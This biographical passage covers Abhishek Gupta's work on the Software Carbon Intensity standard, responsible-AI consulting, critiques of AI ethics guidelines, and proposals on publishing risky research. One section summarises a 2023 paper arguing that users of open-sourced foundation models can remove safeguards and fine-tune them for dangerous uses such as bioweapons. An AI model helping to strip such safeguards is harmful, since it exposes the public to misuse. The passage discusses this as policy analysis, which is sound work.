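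When the Green Software Foundation released a trial version of the SCI in 2021, it stressed that the SCI was not a total carbon footprint. It argued that totals are a poor way to compare two meeting apps with different numbers of users, whereas carbon per minute shows which is more efficient. A rate is therefore useful for choosing between designs, but a company with a climate target also needs to track its total emissions.

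Teams cannot compare scores with different units, since grams per user and grams per transaction measure different things. The foundation requires teams to disclose how they convert units, which parts of the system they counted and how they calculated the score. When a team tests an improvement, it must calculate the scores before and after in the same way.

Even scores in the same unit may not be comparable. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024), the official standard, has a section on "marginal" carbon intensity, the emissions from the extra power generated to meet extra demand. The foundation's current version also allows the grid-wide average, so two teams could run identical software in the same place and report different scores.

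Data on hardware is often missing, especially for software that runs on a cloud provider's machines. Gupta told VentureBeat in 2022 that providers described a rented machine's performance but not necessarily the exact hardware behind it. The foundation tells users to ask their suppliers for data. If they cannot get it, they may use estimates, provided they explain the method. The foundation also began building open datasets, and its *Software Carbon Intensity Guide* (2021) points users to reference values. Estimates may be good enough to show a team whether its own software is improving, but they are a weak basis for comparing different companies' products.

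### Agreement and an international standard

Gupta helped lead the foundation's Standards Working Group from its formation in 2021 until his death. Its members included competing companies, and all of them had to approve the trial version released that December. Asim Hussain, the foundation's executive director, credited Gupta's "tireless efforts" with bringing them to agreement. In his collection of tributes, *Honoring Abhishek Gupta* (2024), Hussain praised Gupta for "finding common ground" and not imposing his will.

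In memorial tributes, other colleagues who had worked on the specification with Gupta remembered him in similar terms. Henry Richardson of WattTime, a non-profit that studies emissions from power grids, said that Gupta's "thoughtfulness and care from day one" had helped make the specification thorough. Sara Bergman of Microsoft called working with him on the first versions one of her proudest moments.

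Gupta's GitHub profile and the foundation's *The Carbon Conundrum and Ethical Quandaries in the Expanding Realm of AI* describe him as the group's chair. Hussain calls him co-chair, and according to the foundation's history, he shared the role with Richardson from the start. Co-chair is probably more accurate. However, the foundation's announcement of the ISO standard, *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification Achieves ISO Standard Status*, quotes Richardson and Navveen Balani of Accenture as co-chairs and does not mention Gupta.

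The SCI became ISO/IEC 21031:2024 on March 22, 2024, according to the IEC (2024), which co-published the standard. Hussain dates publication to late 2023, perhaps referring to an earlier step in the process.

The Green Software Foundation says the SCI went from trial version to ISO standard in less than three years, rather than the typical five to seven, and credits its own way of working. It also helped that its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation, submitted a finished document through a procedure for adopting existing specifications, so ISO and the IEC did not have to write one from scratch.

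### Who uses it

Several large companies have tried the SCI, although most of the evidence comes from the foundation and its members. Accenture calculated a score of 0.025 g per request for an application that handled 890,000 requests a month, or only about 22 kg of carbon a month. The Swiss bank UBS measured two of its banking applications. Autostrade per l'Italia, an Italian motorway operator, reported average savings of 15.1% across 60 applications. The company worked with CAST, a foundation member that sells software for finding such savings.

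Researchers have used the SCI too. Texas State University, another member, compared AI language models and found that one used 27% as much energy as a larger one while giving comparable answers. *DeCEAT* (2026) adapted the score to measure the carbon cost of using AI to write software tests. Its version includes electricity use and the carbon intensity of the grid but omits the hardware term that is so hard to fill in. The foundation's *Measure What Matters* counts more than 15 peer-reviewed papers that refer to the SCI, but the researchers did not necessarily use it.

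In 2025, after Gupta's death, the foundation approved a version for AI systems, called SCI for AI. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) describes it as a guide for customers calculating emissions from the AI they use. SCI for AI does not specify what AI companies must disclose, so customers may still lack the data they need. More than a dozen groups say they are developing standards for AI emissions, but as of August 2026 none was widely used.

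## Advising companies and governments, and his public positions

### Boston Consulting Group

Sometime between August 2021 and June 2023, Gupta left Microsoft for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which had earlier sponsored his institute. The institute's August 2021 report still listed Microsoft as his employer. He had probably moved by September 2022, when *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills) listed him among the contributors to a report by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review. He was a "senior responsible AI leader & expert" at BCG before becoming its director for responsible AI.

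Gupta worked with Steven Mills, BCG's chief AI ethics officer, to help clients build what the firm called "end-to-end responsible AI programs". BCG did not name the clients, so outsiders cannot compare his advice with the results.

In short articles he published in 2021, before the move, he wrote that teams should decide why they needed a system before they built it, and should treat a choice between speed and accuracy as a value judgement. He preferred simple prompts within people's normal work to a separate ethics procedure. He also urged public bodies to examine the AI products they bought, and companies to tell customers how they handled ethics.

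If a bank wanted software to screen loan applications, a team following this approach would first write down what the software was for and who it might harm. Questions about bias would appear in the same system the engineers used to track their other work. The bank would also ask any supplier similar questions and publish its method.

Gupta knew that staff might ignore all this. The advice that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gave a US commission in January 2021 was partly meant to help people win their colleagues' support. He and Mills also argued that the leader of a responsible AI programme needs technical skill. Without it, a leader has to take the engineers' word that a fix works, although technical skill alone will not persuade a sales department to delay a product.

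Gupta also held a fellowship on "augmented collective intelligence" at the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm. He studied how groups of people and machines could combine their different strengths, according to Tech Policy Press, a website he contributed to. For example, a program might propose hundreds of delivery routes, while drivers would know which streets were too narrow for a lorry. BCG described the goal as broader, faster and deeper "exploration and exploitation" of problems and solutions, which means looking for new options and getting more out of the good ones.

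### Advisory posts and honours

Gupta's later biographies list many memberships but rarely explain what he did as a member. The consortium and the Partnership on AI in the table below admit organisations, so he presumably represented one.

| Body | What it does | Gupta's known part |
|---|---|---|
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) | Studies disarmament and international security | Fellow; spoke on a panel about gender bias in military AI in December 2021 |
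| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | Brought outside organisations together to help the US standards agency, NIST, develop ways to test AI | Membership only |
| Accessibility Standards Canada | Develops standards for removing barriers to people with disabilities | Membership only |
| Partnership on AI | Brings companies, universities and non-profits together to write guidance on AI | Two joint workshops and a report in 2020 |
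| Linux Foundation | Hosts open-source software projects and standards | Helped lead work on the carbon standard at its Green Software Foundation |

UNIDIR also listed him as a member of the Standards Council of Canada and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. His UNIDIR fellowship was on national security and technology, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Speaker*, a conference profile from 2024. In February 2021 he published an introduction to the ethics of AI in war. In January 2022 he spoke to Canada's electronic intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, about the technical and organisational obstacles to responsible AI.

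Two other entries are better read as recognition. He represented Canada in the US State Department's International Visitor Leadership Program, which invites promising professionals to meet their American counterparts. The Conversation lists him as a Global Shaper, a member of the World Economic Forum's network for young people.

### Too few regions

By 2020 dozens of organisations were drafting ethical guidelines for AI. In the MIT Technology Review article *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society’s classic mistakes*, Gupta and Heath (2020) warned that these guidelines would reflect only a few regions, particularly North America and northwestern Europe. They welcomed shared international definitions but argued that "fairness", "privacy" and "bias" mean different things in different places, and that standards that overlook this may be useless or harmful.

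Their example of harm was Myanmar, where Facebook was slow in 2018 to act on misinformation that led to human rights abuses. An assessment that Facebook paid for partly blamed the company's content rules, which did not address the country's political and social conditions.

Gupta and Heath also looked at who was missing from advisory groups. UNICEF's expert group on AI for children had nobody from the Middle East, Africa or Asia, although these regions have some of the highest concentrations of young people. The Global AI Ethics Consortium had no founding members from institutions in the Middle East, Africa or Latin America. East Asia, North America and Europe produced 86% of the papers at AI conferences in 2018.

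The Myanmar example is the strongest part of the case because it links ignorance of a place to harm to people there, though the rules at fault were one company's content policies, not AI ethics guidelines. The membership lists prove that people were absent, but not what those people would have changed.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, agreed with the article. He added that participation usually follows funding, and that nobody was setting money aside to include more people. This is a problem for the remedy Gupta and Heath offered from their own experience, the institute's free online meetups, which had attracted a professor in Macau and a student in Mumbai. Anyone with a phone could join the meetups, but attending did not give them a seat on the bodies that wrote the guidelines.

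### India's principles

Gupta soon applied the argument to the country of his birth. In February 2021 he and Ameen Jauhar wrote *AI for AI*, an article for the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank. They called India's efforts on AI ethics "largely derivative" of European and North American ideas. Nobody would object to inclusivity, they wrote, but Indians still had to work out what it meant for more than a billion people with different languages, cultures and incomes. They wanted more research in India and did not want New Delhi to make policy for Nagaland, a state in the far northeast, without knowing what life there was like.

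They also wanted India to stay aligned with its main trading partners, which limits how far its rules can differ from Western ones. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 4* (2024), which cites the article, calls self-reliance across AI supply chains "challenging" because each system has its own chain of suppliers and decisions.

That same month NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published its principles for responsible AI. In October, Than, Gupta and Jauhar (2021) replied in *Critical Analysis of “Responsible AI #AIforAll”* that the document lacked Indian context and contained inaccuracies. They also objected to its "deterministic framing", which usually means treating the course of a technology as inevitable, and its "epistemic incompleteness", or gaps in the knowledge it drew on.

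The complaint about context is too sweeping. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIforAll* (2021) bases its principles on India's Constitution and cites Supreme Court rulings. It also discusses Indian uses of AI, including 1,100 cameras that alerted the authorities to dangerous crowding at a religious festival in 2019. Mohandas, Basu and Tandon's *Comments on the Working Document* had credited the 2020 draft with recognising that responsible AI must meet constitutional duties.

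A narrower complaint, that most countries could adopt the seven principles unchanged, is easier to defend. The principles cover safety, equality, inclusion, privacy, transparency, accountability and "positive human values". NITI Aayog's main partner on the document was the World Economic Forum, which is based in Switzerland. NITI Aayog also acknowledged legal input that Microsoft, then Gupta's employer, had made possible.

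NITI Aayog later tested the principles on facial recognition in a discussion paper, *Responsible AI #AIForAll* (2022). It worked with the Vidhi Centre on the paper and thanked Jauhar by name. This may have had nothing to do with the critique, since NITI Aayog had already thanked the centre for help with the 2021 document.

### How to publish risky research

In 2020, the AI field had few rules about whether and how to publish research that could help people do harm. Gupta's institute and the Partnership on AI held two workshops on the question that May. Gupta, Camylle Lanteigne and Victoria Heath then wrote the institute's response (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020).

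They wanted researchers to think about consequences before starting a project. Authors would publish their expected results in advance, including social effects, and later write a statement of the work's broader impact. Journals would allow extra pages for failed experiments. Peer reviewers would consider a paper from the standpoint of people in different social positions, an idea borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society.

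Their most detailed proposal was a risk score. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of each possible risk from 0 to 5, multiply that rating by a weight for how dangerous the risk was, and add up the results. The journal would average the reviewers' totals. A paper with an average above a set threshold might face rejection, further review by outside experts or stricter conditions for publication.

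An invented example shows a weakness in the method. Say a paper carries a risk of disaster with a weight of 10 and a risk of nuisance with a weight of 2. One reviewer rates the disaster's likelihood at 1 and the nuisance's at 5:

**(10 × 1) + (2 × 5) = 20**

The unlikely disaster scores no higher than the very likely nuisance. If two other reviewers overlook the disaster and give the paper 10 each, the average falls to about 13. With a threshold of 15, the journal would publish the paper even though one reviewer had noticed the danger. Gupta and his colleagues admitted that the process could classify a risky model as safe, but thought it unrealistic to examine every paper strictly.

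They discussed seven possible drawbacks of tighter rules, including the risk that researchers might take rejected work underground, where nobody would scrutinise it. They thought this unlikely because academics and company researchers need respected publications to advance their careers. This argument is only partly convincing, since AI researchers often post papers and code online without waiting for a journal.

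Strict norms could also unfairly hurt new researchers in countries with little AI research, and companies could use safety as an excuse to suppress embarrassing findings. Gupta and his co-authors proposed an appeals process and a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each decision. The list would expose biased editors, but malicious readers might also use it to learn which dangerous papers to look for.

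Staff at the Partnership on AI raised a similar concern a year later in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). They warned that a discussion of possible misuse could become a "roadmap" for people who wanted to do harm, and suggested removing sensitive parts before publication. They recommended a separate review for risk, but said that wide publication was the responsible course for most research. They cited the workshop with Gupta's institute in a note but did not include him in the acknowledgments. He contributed to the consultation, but nobody can say how much he influenced its outcome.

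### Open-sourcing powerful models

The same question arose again in 2023, with higher stakes because companies were now deciding whether to release entire AI models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) has 22 authors, with Gupta listed last. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many tasks. Open-sourcing one means publishing its design and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can use and change it. Elizabeth Seger was the contact for the paper, which includes a note that the listed authors do not necessarily endorse all of its claims.

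Seger and her co-authors accepted that open-sourcing had done far more good than harm for most software. They expected the balance to change for some future models that could help people make biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. They gave four reasons:

- Users of an open model can remove its safeguards and train it further to do dangerous things.
- Attackers can study the model closely and find weaknesses they would otherwise have missed.
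- Defenders need a lot of time and money to research those weaknesses, and the fixes are rarely simple.
- The developer cannot make everyone install a fix, and malicious users have good reason not to.

A company also cannot take a model back once people have copied it. The authors therefore wanted developers to assess the risks before release, including what users might do by training the model further. They asked governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough, possibly through licences or liability law.

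Supporters of open-sourcing object that keeping models closed prevents outsiders from checking them, slows innovation and leaves a few large companies in control of AI. Seger and colleagues replied that companies could instead give selected researchers and auditors special access, join secure collaborations to speed up useful work, and let the public take part in decisions about AI.

These alternatives deal better with the first two objections than with the third. Auditors can find faults in a model accessed through a company's servers, although the company can usually choose the auditors. But a small firm that builds its business on such a model still depends on the owner, who can change the price or the terms. The authors admitted their alternatives had shortcomings. They also thought the models of 2023 had arguably not yet reached the most dangerous level, so their case rested largely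 on a forecast.

Gupta did not oppose open source in general. In March 2021 he had published an article arguing that free and open-source software should be the future of responsible AI, since it could help hold the makers of ethics tools accountable. The two positions are compatible, because a tool for measuring bias is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. In 2024 the Software Freedom Conservancy scheduled his talk on "the Dilemma of Open-Sourcing AI Models".

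Gupta's own opinion on catastrophic risk is harder to establish. The 2020 report on publishing research calls it "critical" to understand "tail risks", meaning unlikely but very severe outcomes, and compares AI with fields of biology in which well-meant research can be misused. The 2023 paper goes much further, but its note on endorsement makes it poor evidence of what any one author believed. Neither gives Gupta's estimate of how likely a catastrophe was. He told Tech Brew in 2023 that he wanted to avoid a world "where we serve machines more than they serve us", but he seems to have been at least partly joking, since he began his next sentence with "More seriously".

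### A fellow ethicist in industry

Daniel Schiff, who co-directs the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University, recalled in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025) that he and Gupta became industry leaders in AI ethics at the same time, Gupta at BCG and Schiff at the bank JPMorgan Chase. He called these "complex positions for ethicists to inhabit". Both took the jobs because they believed that AI ethics had to work in practice, and they helped each other with organisational problems.

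In a tribute for Gupta's own institute, Schiff called him "one of the voices I admired above all" in AI ethics, but did not describe any particular problem they had solved. In March 2025 Schiff's lab and the institute started *AI Policy Corner*, a series in the institute's newsletter in which students analyse AI laws and policies from around the world, including Kenya and Turkey. Schiff described it as an attempt to help sustain Gupta's legacy.
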